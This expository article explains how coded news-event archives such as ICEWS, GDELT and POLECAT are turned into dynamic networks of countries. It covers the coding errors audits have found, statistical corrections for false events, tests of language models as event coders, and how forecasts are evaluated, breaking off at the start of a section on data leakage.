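# Forecasting relations between countries from coded news events: dynamic network models and how they are tested

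## From news reports to a network of countries that changes over time

Political event data are records of who did what to whom, and when, according to the news. Each record holds a date, the actor, the target and a code for the type of action, such as a threat, a visit, a shipment of aid or an airstrike. Political scientists have collected these records since the 1960s, at first by hand and later by computer, and the largest archives now hold millions of them. Because each record links one actor to another, researchers can treat an archive as a network that changes as new events come in, with countries as its nodes and their dealings as its links. They fit models to this network to forecast later events, to work out which countries influence which, and to warn of crises. How the news is coded and how the network is built both limit what a model can learn.

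### From a sentence to a record

Schrodt (2014), in *Open Event Data*, works through the opening sentence of a New York Times report of 18 December 2007, about Iraqi leaders criticising Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants in northern Iraq. The program TABARI turns the sentence into two event records. In one, the source is the Iraqi government, the target is Turkey and the action is criticism. In the other, the source is Turkey, the target is a Kurdish rebel group in Iraq and the action is a use of military force.

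Coding even a sentence this short requires decisions about the date and the target. The criticism came on Monday, but the bombing happened on Sunday, a date the report gives only in its next sentence. A program that reads only the lead sentence has to get the bombing's date from somewhere else. Someone building a network of countries also has to decide whether to count the airstrike as something Turkey did to Iraq. Massoud Barzani, the leader of Iraq's Kurdish region, saw it roughly that way when he condemned a violation of Iraqi sovereignty. But the airstrike could also be left out, because Turkey was bombing rebels and not the Iraqi state.

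TABARI and its successors looked up verb phrases in one dictionary and the names of actors in another. They coded the phrase "threw weight behind", for instance, as diplomatic cooperation. The actor dictionaries also need dates, because people change jobs. In *ICEWS Dictionaries*, Boschee, Lautenschlager and colleagues give named people and groups affiliations that vary with time, so a politician's name can stand for a government in some years and not in others. If a phrase was missing from the dictionaries, the programs produced no record.

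The codes come from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). Gerner, Schrodt and colleagues presented it in 2002, in a paper whose abstract appears in Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*. They designed it for studying how third parties mediate in disputes, and it became the general standard more or less by default. CAMEO has 20 top-level categories, numbered 01 to 20, and more than 200 finer ones beneath them. Beieler (2016), in *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data*, uses protest to illustrate the hierarchy. Category 14 covers all protest, and code 1411, under 141, is a demonstration for a change of leadership. In the Turkish example, the criticism has the code 111, within category 11 (disapprove). Schrodt's slide gives the airstrike the code 223, which must belong to an older scheme, since CAMEO's top-level categories stop at 20. CAMEO puts airstrikes in category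 19 (fight).

Two hundred categories are too many for most purposes, so researchers often merge them into four quad classes, which separate cooperation from conflict and words from deeds. In Schrodt's version, categories 01 to 05 are verbal cooperation (statements, appeals, meetings), 06 to 09 are material cooperation (aid, for example), 10 to 14 are verbal conflict (demands, criticism, threats, protest) and 15 to 20 are material conflict (from shows of force to mass violence). Merging loses less information than one might expect. When CAMEO's designers compared it with its predecessor WEIS on news from the Balkans, the Levant and West Africa, the monthly counts in the four classes correlated above 0.90 in most of the data sets.

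Records also include a Goldstein score, a number from −10 to +10 that rates how hostile or cooperative an action is. A military attack scores −10. The score depends only on the type of event. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, points out that a protest by ten people therefore gets the same score as a protest by 10,000. Schrodt calls the scale's origins arbitrary and the CAMEO version worse. He says violent events dominate any total and hide low-level cooperation. He also says simple counts of events do almost as well, which is a good reason to model the counts directly.

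### ICEWS, GDELT and POLECAT

Much of this research uses an archive that grew out of a forecasting project, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the project in 2008 under Sean O'Brien. In its first phase, several teams competed to predict crises from historical data. Lockheed Martin won with a combination of six models, including simulations of political factions, logistic regressions and models of geographical networks.

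Such models used the event records as input, and from 2015 the project published these records on Harvard's Dataverse repository. Jian, Cao and Ward (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes*, count more than 17 million events in the archive from 1995 onward, each with a date, a source, a target, an event type and a Goldstein score. Coverage is global, but Schrodt (2023) notes in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* that a disproportionate share of the events comes from Asia. Users in the US government can read the news texts behind the records, but the public cannot because of copyright. The ICEWS team also released monthly series, which Lautenschlager, Shellman and Ward built from the coded events (*ICEWS Event Aggregations*).

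GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, also uses CAMEO but goes back further, with event files starting in 1979. According to GDELT's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013), each record contains two actors and what one did to the other, as in ICEWS, plus the average tone of the coverage, several measures of media attention and estimated map coordinates. Anyone can download the raw event and graph files, which by GDELT's count total more than 2.5 terabytes for a single year. The two archives share a code scheme but are not interchangeable, because different programs process different collections of news to produce them.

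ICEWS stopped on 11 April 2023, and the POLECAT dataset replaced it. POLECAT uses a new scheme, PLOVER (Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records), which replaces CAMEO's long list of detailed codes with broad event types. It records the detail in separate fields, with a mode for how the event happened and a context for why. COERCE, for example, has modes such as arrest, censor and deport. The online guide from the Open Event Data Alliance, a group of researchers who promote open event data, lists 18 event types. Schrodt's 2023 list has 16, without the separate types for crime and investigation.

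Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries*, also replaced the dictionaries with a set of classifiers, one per event type, trained on news stories that people had labelled by hand. Each classifier is a small language model that detects whether a story reports one type of event, such as an assault, a protest or a meeting. Other models then pick the mode and the context, and find the phrases that name the actor, the recipient, the place and the date. Finally, each actor is matched to a Wikipedia article and assigned a role, such as military. A classifier can take the context of words into account, which a dictionary could hardly do. For example, "rolled into town" means something different after "an aid convoy" than after "an armored column".

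But a coder that infers events from context also records more of them. Halterman and colleagues found that the event type MOBILIZE, which is rare in ICEWS, is fairly common in POLECAT. When police disperse a protest, the trained classifier infers that somebody sent them there, whereas a dictionary would need an explicit mention. Schrodt also concedes that POLECAT produces too many false positives.

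Joining the two archives at April 2023 would produce an apparent worldwide surge in mobilisation, caused by the software. Public statements and appeals would vanish, because PLOVER has no counterpart to CAMEO's categories 01 and 02. Some events would also change quad class. Schrodt's grouping of CAMEO puts protest under verbal conflict and puts sanctions and other cuts in relations under material conflict, while the Open Event Data Alliance table does the reverse. *A generalized Bayesian method for identifying local and global changepoints* (2026), a study of POLECAT networks, counts both protests and sanctions as material conflict, citing a later version of the coding manual.

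POLECAT and ICEWS both coded about five years of the same period's news. POLECAT's developers planned to extend it back to 2010, but in August 2023 it went back only to 2018, because the news texts cost money and a week of data took about 16 hours to process. A researcher could use the overlap to measure how the two systems' counts differ for each dyad, or pair of countries. It is simpler to keep each analysis within one archive. Jian and colleagues, for instance, stop in 2022, and *CountTRuCoLa* (2025), a study of forecasting rules, treats ICEWS for 1995 to 2022 and POLECAT for 2018 to 2022 as separate datasets.

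It is unclear whether POLECAT is still being updated in late 2026. *POLECAT Documentation* describes a database built from more than a thousand sources in seven languages, updated hourly and posted weekly. But the changepoint study, from November 2026, uses networks that end on 30 June 2024, and Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026), in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*, use data up to July 2024. These dates don't prove that the updates stopped, because the changepoint study borrowed its networks from an earlier paper and researchers often work for years with one download. Anyone planning a live forecasting system would need to check the repository first.

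The tools that code events may change again, this time to language models. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tests these models on the PLOVER scheme and shows how fine the scheme's distinctions can be. When an Algerian dissident announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the correct code is THREATEN, a verbal conflict, but when he carries it out, the code is PROTEST, a material conflict.

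### The same events as a list, a tensor and a series of networks

Six invented events among three invented countries are enough to show what happens next.

| Date | Source | Target | Action (CAMEO category) | Quad class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Arvia | Boria | threatens (13) | verbal conflict |
| 5 March | Boria | Arvia | threatens (13) | verbal conflict |
| 6 March | Arvia | Boria | threatens (13) | verbal conflict |
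| 20 March | Cordia | Arvia | sends aid (07) | material cooperation |
| 9 April | Boria | Arvia | moves troops to the border (15) | material conflict |
| 16 April | Cordia | Boria | criticises (11) | verbal conflict |

The table is already one of the three representations, a list of dated events. It keeps the events in order, so we can see that Arvia threatened, Boria answered two days later, and Arvia threatened again the next day. Statisticians who work with such lists usually model an intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time for a dyad at a given moment. The intensity may jump after a threat and then fade. Computer scientists call much the same list a temporal knowledge graph and write each row as four items: subject, relation, object, and time.

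A count tensor is a table with four dimensions (sender, receiver, action type and period) in which each cell holds the number of events, without their exact dates. With three countries, four quad classes and two months, it has 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72 cells, of which 24 pair a country with itself and stay unused. The cell for verbal conflict from Arvia toward Boria in March holds a 2. Four other cells hold a 1, and the remaining 43 usable cells hold zero. Most cells are also zero in real archives. Two hundred countries, 20 action types and the 336 months from 1995 to 2022 give about 267 million usable cells, so even if each of ICEWS's 17 million events fell in a different cell, more than 90% of the cells would be empty.

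Summing the tensor over the action types of interest gives one weighted network per period. If we sum over both kinds of conflict, the March network has a link of weight 2 from Arvia to Boria and a link of weight 1 from Boria to Arvia. The April network has links of weight 1 from Boria to Arvia and from Cordia to Boria. Cordia's aid is not included because it isn't conflict.

The list determines the tensor, and the tensor determines the networks, but information is lost along the way. For example, nobody can tell from the March network that Arvia threatened first.

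### Choices that shape the network

Suppose a researcher ignores direction and records only whether any conflict took place. Arvia and Boria then have a link in both March and April, so their relations look unchanged even though the conflict escalated from threats to troops. Other choices would have shown the escalation. Published studies make very different choices, so a result about "the network of countries" in one study may not hold in another.

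The first step is to choose which countries to include. Jian and colleagues rank economies by size in every year and keep the 60 with the best median rank. *Tensor State Space-based Dynamic Multilayer Network Modeling* (2025) uses 30 countries, and the changepoint study keeps 197. A short list of large countries gives a dense network with plenty of data on every pair, but it leaves out many small states that might matter most for a warning system.

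The next choice is which action types to include. Jian and colleagues keep only CAMEO categories 01 to 08, so closeness in their model reflects only cooperation. The changepoint study keeps only material conflict. The tensor study keeps all four quad classes and gives each its own layer, so verbal cooperation between two countries can rise while material cooperation falls. Combining all action types in one count makes the results much harder to interpret, because two countries that fight a lot and two that trade a lot would both look close.

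Researchers also have to decide how long each period should be. The changepoint study uses 184 weekly networks and the tensor study uses 95 monthly ones, while Jian and colleagues avoid periods and model the dates of events directly. Totals over long periods can hide when events happened. For example, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, Japan and South Korea, and the United States and China had similar total numbers of cooperative events from 1995 to 2022, but very different monthly histories. Across such pairs, Jian and colleagues see abrupt starts, repeated bursts and gradual drift. Short periods have a different problem, because most pairs of countries do nothing newsworthy in a given week.

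A link between two countries can record how many events occurred or only whether any did. The changepoint study links two countries in a given week if there was at least one event between them, and the tensor study also reduces its data to yes or no. This keeps a single crisis that produces hundreds of reports from dominating the data, but it also treats one border incident the same as a month of shelling.

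The remaining choice is whether to keep the direction of events, that is, which country acted toward which. *Common-Individual Embedding for Dynamic Networks with Temporal Group Structure* (2025) analyses monthly POLECAT conflict networks and discards direction, though it acknowledges that one side often starts a conflict. Jian and colleagues also pool the two directions, but they first check whether doing so matters.

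### Reciprocity, transitivity and dependent dyads

Reciprocity is the tendency of countries to return what they receive. Jian and colleagues measure it on total counts. Write W(i,j) for the number of events from country i to country j. Then

reciprocity = 1 − (sum over pairs of |W(i,j) − W(j,i)|) ÷ (sum of all W(i,j)).

The value is 1 if the two countries in every pair send each other the same number of events, and 0 if events in every pair go only one way. Among the invented countries, Arvia and Boria each sent the other two events, so their difference is zero. Cordia sent one event to each of the others and received none, which adds two to the sum of the differences. There are six events in total, so reciprocity is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

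For cooperation among the 60 economies, Jian and colleagues get 0.934, so only 6.6 per cent of the volume is a net imbalance. This supports their decision to ignore direction, but less strongly than it appears to. Meetings are mutual, and coders commonly record them once in each direction, which raises the measure. The figure also pools 28 years, so imbalances in shorter periods can cancel out. Arvia and Boria balance perfectly over two months, even though Arvia did more of the threatening in March and only Boria acted in April. Forecasters still need direction to predict which country will act next, and researchers need it to study attacks or sanctions, which the figure excludes.

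Transitivity is the tendency of two countries with a common partner to deal with each other as well. To measure it, researchers usually take all cases in which one country has links to two others and calculate the share in which those two are also linked. With all six invented events included and direction ignored, each country is linked to both of the others, so the share is 1. With only April's conflict included, Boria is linked to Arvia and Cordia, but those two are not linked to each other, so the share is 0. The signs of the links can also matter. Cordia helps Arvia and criticises Arvia's opponent, a pattern familiar from alliances.

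A model that treats dyads as independent ignores all this. It computes the probability of a whole network by multiplying the probabilities of its pairs, as if news about Arvia and Boria carried no information about Cordia. This discards evidence. It also makes the researcher too confident, because the 19,306 pairs in a weekly network of 197 countries are not independent observations. When the members of an alliance break off relations with the same country on the same day, dozens of pairs change because of one decision.

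Some of the dependence comes from the coding. Beieler notes that a meeting of three actors would typically produce nine coded events, because the coder goes through the combinations of actors. Such meetings are common in diplomacy. Ahrabian and colleagues removed POLECAT records that lacked a usable pair or group of actors, which cut 2.23 million records to about 556,000. They found that roughly a quarter of the remaining records involved more than two parties. Their example is a joint trade deal among China, Japan and South Korea, which can't be distinguished from three separate deals once it is split into pairs.

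A model can let dyads depend on one another without representing every triangle. Jian and colleagues give each country a latent position, a location estimated from the data so that countries placed close together interact more. They treat dyads as independent given these positions, but third countries still matter because two countries that are both near a third cannot be very far from each other. The positions can't explain the burst of records that a summit produces on one day.

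### Three uses of the records

The first use is to forecast later events in the same archive. For example, a model might use everything recorded up to 31 March to predict how many hostile acts Boria will direct at Arvia in April. The cutoff date makes this a forecast. Ahrabian and colleagues distinguish forecasting, in which a model uses only data from before the date in question, from completion, in which it may also use data from the same time and afterwards. Filling in a blank April cell using the rest of April's data is completion, which is much easier, and success at it is weak evidence that a model can forecast. Even a true forecast predicts records of events, and the number of records depends on how closely journalists were watching. Jian and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their estimates describe the reported interaction network.

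Inferring influence takes more than prediction. We can't conclude that Arvia's threats caused Boria's troop movement just because they came first, or even because they help to predict it. Both governments may have been reacting to something that no record contains, such as a planned election or a secret arms purchase. A forecaster can use the threats as a warning sign either way, but a diplomat deciding whether to ask Arvia to tone them down needs to know whether they influence what Boria does.

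The third use is to predict outcomes recorded separately from the event data, such as wars, rebellions or international crises. This was an aim of ICEWS from the beginning. *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, lists whether each of several kinds of crisis occurred in a given country in a given month. An event of interest is made up of many smaller events, so no single record amounts to one. Predicting such outcomes comes closest to what a government wants from an early warning system, and it guards against a model that has only learned the quirks of the software that coded its data. This use also has the least data, because an archive with millions of records may contain only a handful of wars between states.

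## Whether the event records match what happened

Errors in event records carry over into the forecasting models trained on them. A record may describe something that never happened (a false event) or repeat an event already in the archive (a duplicate), and some events are never recorded (missed events). A record can also name the wrong actor or reverse the two actors, so that the victim of an attack is listed as the attacker. The main audits have measured false, missed and duplicate events, mostly for protests and political violence inside countries. They provide much less evidence about wrong actors and reversed direction, which matter a great deal in a network of countries.

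### False events and duplicates

*Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known audit. The researchers chose GDELT's protest records because GDELT links most of its newer records to the stories behind them. Of 431,549 records up to 2 July 2014, 344,481 had a working link. The researchers used keywords and dates to drop stories that didn't seem to be about a current protest, and removed duplicates, which left 113,932 records. A trained classifier labelled 49.5% of these as referring to actual protests, roughly the share found when people coded 1,000 records by hand.

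Their main finding is that only 21% of the records with working links indicate a true protest. (The published counts imply about 16%, so the 21% must be a share of a somewhat different total.) The other 79% includes duplicates, which are real protests counted again, as well as records that GDELT's software wrongly coded as protests. These two problems need different fixes.

Some false records arise because the word "protest" has more than one meaning. *Using Big Data to monitor societal events shows promise* (Singer, 2016) quotes David Lazer, one of the auditors, on candidates who "protest" a rival's comments without any demonstration taking place. Others come from reading one sentence at a time, because a sentence about an old event often looks the same as one about a new event.

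ICEWS did better than GDELT. About 80% of its protest records were correct after keyword filtering, compared with 49.5% of GDELT's filtered records. Wang and colleagues estimated that duplicates made up less than 20% of the events ICEWS recorded. The other 19 CAMEO categories had similar problems in both archives.

The figure for ICEWS drops when the task is to reconstruct a network. In a study of anti-government protest networks, *The Limits of Studying Networks Via Event Data*, Jäger (2018) found that ICEWS had a precision of 46.1%, meaning that 53.9% of its records were wrong. The figure is probably lower because a network link is correct only if both actors are correct, whereas a count of protests can be correct even if an actor is misnamed. Fritz, Mehrl and colleagues (2021), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, cite Jäger and an older study by King and Lowe for error rates above 60%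 in machine-coded conflict data. That is higher than the 53.9% implied by Jäger's precision figure, so it must refer to something else.

The evidence is thinner for relations between countries. ICEWS contains 263 records of the type "detonate nuclear weapons" between 1995 and 2019, although no country has used one in war since 1945. We can also compare the ICEWS records of the 2014 crisis over Crimea and the Donbas with a timeline of 30 events compiled from 971 documents. ICEWS has dozens of records of signed agreements around the time Ukraine backed out of a trade deal with the European Union, because so many news stories discussed a possible agreement. Records of Viktor Yanukovych rejecting the deal continue after his removal from the presidency, because journalists kept explaining how the crisis began. The records of military force show roughly when the fighting started and who took part,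 but nobody could identify a particular battle from them.

A monthly network might still be useful despite errors like these, because it would show the right countries becoming hostile in about the right month. The errors do more damage to a model that depends on the order of individual events.

### Missed events

These archives can't include events that no journalist reported. Researchers need a second list of events, compiled in a different way, to find out how many are missing.

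Wang and colleagues compared two automated archives, GDELT and ICEWS, with the Gold Standard Report, a hand-coded list of Latin American protests. The average correlation with this list was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS, and the two archives correlated with each other at only 0.317. ICEWS and SPEED, a database that combines human and automated coding, agreed on just 10.3% of events. Part of the disagreement arises because the designers of ICEWS wanted to record strategic interactions, often between states, while those of the Gold Standard Report wanted local detail. Agreement improved when protests surged, as in Venezuela in early 2014, when the researchers counted events by week or month instead of by day, and in countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil. The improvement from counting over longer periods is a good argument for monthly networks. However, the records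 are weakest for quiet countries with little press coverage, where a warning would be most useful.

*The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data* (Bagozzi, Brandt and colleagues, 2018) compares event data on Colombia with a better record, kept by the Colombian research centre CINEP. CINEP has documented the country's conflict for more than forty years, using national and regional newspapers, victims' testimony and NGO reports. It recorded violence against civilians by rebels or paramilitaries in 1,029 of 11,220 municipality-years (one municipality in one year) from 2000 to 2009. The table compares CINEP's record with ICEWS and with GED, a hand-coded dataset, using counts from the *Supplemental Appendix for The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias*.

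| Dataset and news agency | Municipality-years with violence | Also in CINEP | Share confirmed | Share of CINEP's cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS, Reuters | 117 | 31 | 26% | 97% |
| ICEWS, EFE | 228 | 65 | 29% | 94% |
| GED, Reuters | 81 | 43 | 53% | 96% |
| GED, EFE | 161 | 72 | 45% | 93% |

The last column exaggerates the problem because the researchers deliberately kept only events from one agency at a time. Reuters and EFE together supplied just 41% of the relevant ICEWS events, so the full archive must miss fewer. Total accuracy was 90% or 91% for all four datasets, but an empty file would also have scored 91%, because most municipalities had no violence in most years.

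Bagozzi and colleagues conclude that machine-coded data are as valid as human-coded data. The table only partly supports this. Both kinds of coding miss nearly all of CINEP's cases, but about half of GED's cases also appear in CINEP, compared with only about a quarter of those in ICEWS. The conclusion rests mainly on statistical models fitted to each dataset, which predicted CINEP's cases about equally well, though not very well. But these models all predicted violence from the same three facts about a municipality (its population, population growth and forest cover), so their predictions could easily be similar even if the underlying records were not.

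The same study also covers government repression in 46 African countries in 2012 and 2013. It compares ICEWS with SCAD, a hand-coded dataset, using only stories from the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse (AFP). From AFP stories, SCAD recorded repression in 76 country-months and ICEWS in 325, but only 54 country-months appeared in both. Since both datasets used the same news agency here, the disagreement must come from the coding and from different definitions of repression.

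Comparing two news agencies' reports also gives a rough estimate of how much repression both missed. In ICEWS, AP stories showed repression in 149 country-months and AFP stories in 325, with 106 in common. AP therefore caught about a third of AFP's cases. If the agencies reported independently, AP also caught about a third of all cases, and the total would be 149 × 325 ÷ 106, or about 457. Together the agencies reported 368, which would leave about 89 that neither did.

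Bagozzi and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this idea, developed by Cook and colleagues. If F is the probability that repression occurred, and m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each agency missed it, then

probability that both agencies are silent = (1 − F) + m₁ × m₂ × F.

The first term covers months without repression, and the second covers months in which both agencies missed it. The method estimates F and the two miss rates together. In simulations where the sources missed 85% and 90% of events, the 95% confidence intervals from an ordinary regression never contained the true values, while those from the simplest two-source model contained them more than 92% of the time.

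The method assumes no false events and that, once the model has accounted for known influences, one agency's misses are unrelated to the other's. The second assumption is doubtful because editors at AP and AFP follow many of the same stories. If both tend to ignore the same places, the estimate of 89 is too low. In the African data, an agency was less likely to miss repression in a country if it ran more stories about that country on subjects other than conflict.

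### What the errors do to a network

One false record can change the structure of a small network. In the earlier example of the invented countries Arvia, Boria and Cordia, Boria moved troops to Arvia's border in April and Cordia criticised Boria, so the conflict network had two links and no triangle. If a minister from Arvia "attacks" Cordia's tariff policy in a speech and a program codes this as an assault, the new link completes the triangle and raises transitivity from 0 to 1. A researcher might then conclude that conflict spreads to third parties.

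Recording an event in the wrong direction keeps the link between the two countries but changes which one seems responsible. If the record of the troop movement swaps the two countries, Arvia appears to have committed three of the four hostile acts between them instead of two, and reciprocity over all six events falls from 0.67 to 0.33. This error would not affect a study that ignores direction. Recording the wrong actor does more damage because it removes a true link and usually adds a false one.

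Duplicate records overstate events that several outlets report. If five newspapers carry Cordia's single criticism of Boria and each story becomes a record, Cordia looks like the most hostile of the three countries. Recording only whether a link exists solves this problem but makes false records more harmful, because a link based on one mistaken record counts as much as any other. In a network of 197 countries, if one pair in a thousand gets a false record in a given week, the network gains about 19 false links.

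Missed events distort comparisons between countries. Suppose Arvia and Boria commit ten hostile acts against each other every month, and so do Dovia and Estia. Journalists report 80% of the acts in the first pair and 20% in the second. The archive then has eight records a month for the first pair and two for the second, so the first looks four times as hostile. If journalists cover all of Arvia's dealings this closely, Arvia will also look like the hub of the network, even if it is no more active than its neighbours.

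Changes in news coverage create apparent trends in event records. Wang and colleagues point out that GDELT added sources over the years without fully disclosing how, so a spike in its records is hard to interpret. ICEWS kept a more consistent set of sources. If new sources double the number of records, established links become twice as heavy, and some pairs of countries are linked for the first time. Dividing by the total number of records corrects the weights but doesn't remove the new links. The choice of sources can also matter a lot. The ONS describes a ten-day comparison in which GDELT's ten leading news sources had no overlap with those of Event Registry, another monitoring service.

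### Modelling false events separately

Fritz and colleagues offer a statistical remedy for false events. They start from a relational event model, which describes how quickly events occur between each pair of actors, and treat the recorded events as a mixture of two streams, one true and one spurious. For actors a and b at time t, the intensity of recorded events is

λ(a,b,t) = λ₁(a,b,t) + λ₀,

where

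λ₁(a,b,t) = exp[f(t) + θ · s(a,b,t)] and λ₀ = exp(α₀).

Here λ₁ is the intensity of true events, which depends on a smooth trend f(t) and on statistics s with weights θ, such as how often the two actors have fought before and how many opponents they share. These statistics use only events that the model currently treats as true. The intensity of spurious events, λ₀, is the same for every pair at all times.

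Nobody knows which records are spurious, so the method alternates between two steps. It first labels each record in order as "true" or "spurious" at random, with the probability of "true" equal to λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₀). Then it re-estimates both intensities from the labelled records. After many rounds, the researchers average the results, so the estimates reflect uncertainty about the labels.

In a test on 1,000 simulated datasets with 40 actors, about 5% of the events were false. Even this small share made the ordinary model much less accurate. It estimated one weight, whose true value was 2, at 1.56 on average, and its 95% interval contained the true value in only 0.3% of the runs. The new model, which corrects for false events, gave an average estimate of 1.98, and its interval contained the true value in 95% of the runs. When there were no false events, the two models gave nearly identical results,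 so the correction does little harm when it isn't needed.

In the first real application, the researchers used 4,362 hand-coded clashes among 68 armed groups in the Syrian civil war in 2017 and 2018. The model classified about 1.1% of the clashes as spurious, and the findings hardly changed. In the second, the researchers used Bluetooth signals from 58 students' phones to study who socialised with whom in a dormitory, and estimated that 3.3% of the encounters were spurious. But when other researchers checked wearable badges, a similar technology, against video, about 20% of the detected interactions were false.

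I don't take the low Syrian figure as proof that the data are clean, because the model can only detect false events that look like random noise.

The model will tend to accept false victory claims because they usually concern groups that really are fighting each other. It will also accept most duplicates, since a second record right after the first looks like continued fighting.

The constant λ₀ also creates a problem for early warning. If the spurious intensity is 0.01 events a day, a record is 90% likely to be true for a pair with a true intensity of 0.09, but only 9% likely for a pair with a true intensity of 0.001. The model is therefore most likely to classify a record as spurious when it reports the first clash between two countries with peaceful relations.

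A more realistic λ₀ could vary with press attention, but the spurious intensity can't depend on the same covariates as the true one. Fritz and colleagues also have to assume that the two streams are independent given the model's covariates. Without these assumptions, the data aren't enough to separate the streams. The method doesn't correct for missed events. It is most useful for the purpose they recommend, which is checking whether a finding survives some random noise. Nobody has shown that it works on an archive in which half the records are wrong, since the simulations had only a tenth of that share.

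### Language models as coders

Better coding would reduce the errors at their source. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* tests four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,033 news passages that people had labelled under the PLOVER scheme. The source and target were already marked in each passage, and the model had to choose the action. One condition gave the model only the category names, and another gave it an enriched codebook with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.

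The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A category's F1 combines the share of the model's labels for that category that are correct with the share of the category's true cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores, with rare categories counting as much as common ones.

| Level of the scheme | Category names only | Enriched codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or conflict (2 classes) | 0.893 | 0.914 |
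| Quad classes (4) | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| Event types (15) | 0.457 | 0.633 |

The language models were good at telling cooperation from conflict even without instructions. For the quad classes, which many network studies use, the codebook made a large difference. At the finest level, an older dictionary-based program scored 0.463, about the same as the language models without a codebook. The best system, which scored 0.824, used a language model only to compare each passage with hand-written statements, and then followed a decision tree.

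The study also examined whether the models were following the codebook. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries, which changes none of the rules, altered the event type assigned to 21.2% of a subset of 312 passages. Accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the new mistakes roughly offset the corrected ones. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore miss how many records had changed.

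In another test, the researchers swapped the category names so that, for example, the definition of a protest was labeled MOBILIZE. Scores with the enriched codebook fell to 0.081. This suggests the models relied on the names' usual meanings, but the prompts still contained some of the original names, so the instructions were partly contradictory.

These are small models, and larger ones may well do better. More importantly, the passages always contained an event and had the actors marked, so the experiment can't measure how often a language model would invent an event, count it twice, pick the wrong country or reverse the direction.

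### What a test on later records measures

Most forecasting studies fit a model to the earlier part of an archive and test it on the later part, so they score it on how well it predicts reported events. Random false events tend to lower the score because nobody can predict them, but reporting bias can raise it because press attention changes slowly, so later coverage resembles the coverage the model was fitted to.

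In the earlier example, two dyads each have ten hostile acts a month, but journalists report eight in one and two in the other. A model that learns these counts and forecasts eight and two for next month will look very accurate. But it has learned how much news coverage each dyad gets, so it would mislead anyone who used it to decide which dispute was more dangerous. The forecast is still useful for predicting what will be in the news.

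Testing the model on a different archive helps only if that archive misses different events. Running new software on the same newspapers can expose coding errors, but not events the newspapers didn't report. Even a second news agency may not be enough, because in Africa both AP and AFP were more likely to miss repression in countries they wrote less about. Records like CINEP's, which include local newspapers and testimony from victims, would allow a much stronger test, but few countries have them.

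## How a forecast is scored against later events

A good result is much stronger evidence in some tests of these models than in others. The weakest test is to check a model against the same records used to fit it. The strongest is to publish a forecast before the events happen and compare it with what follows. How a model ranks against others can also depend on the measure used to score it.

### Five kinds of test

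The easiest test is how well a model fits its training data, the records used to fit it. A good fit proves little, because a model with enough adjustable numbers will also reproduce accidents of the data that won't happen again, a problem called overfitting. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) partly corrects for this by penalizing each adjustable number. *Tensor State Space-based Dynamic Multilayer Network Modeling* uses AIC to choose four latent dimensions for its ICEWS network. AIC is a reasonable way to choose between versions of one model, but the version that describes the past best may not forecast best. In *Generalized Bayesian Inference for Dynamic Random Dot Product Graphs* (2025), a study of POLECAT conflict networks, a version with rougher paths for the countries' latent positions fitted the observed weeks best, but a smoother version that extends each path in a straight line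 gave the best forecasts of later weeks.

A harder test is to hide some cells of the count tensor at random, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. In cross-validation, researchers repeat this until every cell has been hidden once. This exposes overfitting, but it still tests completion rather than forecasting. Splitting a list of events at random is worse, because two newspapers' records of the same airstrike may end up one in the training data and the other in the test data.

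To test a forecast, the researcher first holds out one later block of time. In their simulations, Jian and colleagues fit their model to the first 90% of the period and predict the final tenth. The model has no latent positions for that final tenth, so they extend each country's path in two ways. One leaves the country where it was at the cutoff, and the other keeps it moving at its last speed. This design is weak because the result depends on a single start date. If the final block happens to be calm, a forecast of no change will look very accurate.

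Repeating a forecast from a moving start date avoids relying on a single test period. In *What Can We Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, Cranmer and Desmarais (2017) argue for testing political theories this way and use the start of interstate conflicts as their example. They forecast each year from 1979 to 2001, using conflicts from the previous one, five or ten years. Accuracy varied widely from year to year, so a test on one year could have been very misleading.

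Moving the start date also lets researchers compare forecasts at different distances into the future. In *State-Space Modeling of Time-Varying Spillovers on Networks* (2025), the advantage of including network links disappeared by four steps ahead, and the model without links was better at eight.

The strongest test is a forecast published before the events. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts involving a state. The teams had until 23 June 2024 to submit forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also supplied forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, because a single year yields few outbreaks of violence to score.

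Cranmer and Desmarais argue that, statistically, it hardly matters whether the test events have already happened, as long as they are not in the training set. This is true of the model but not of the person building it. Anyone who chooses variables today for a test on 2014 knows about Crimea. (Language models trained on later news have the same problem in a worse form.)

### How information from the future gets in

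If a model receives information that was unavailable on the forecast date, its score will be too high. This is one form of leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage more broadly as a spurious relationship created by how researchers collect, sample or process data. It cites reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers.

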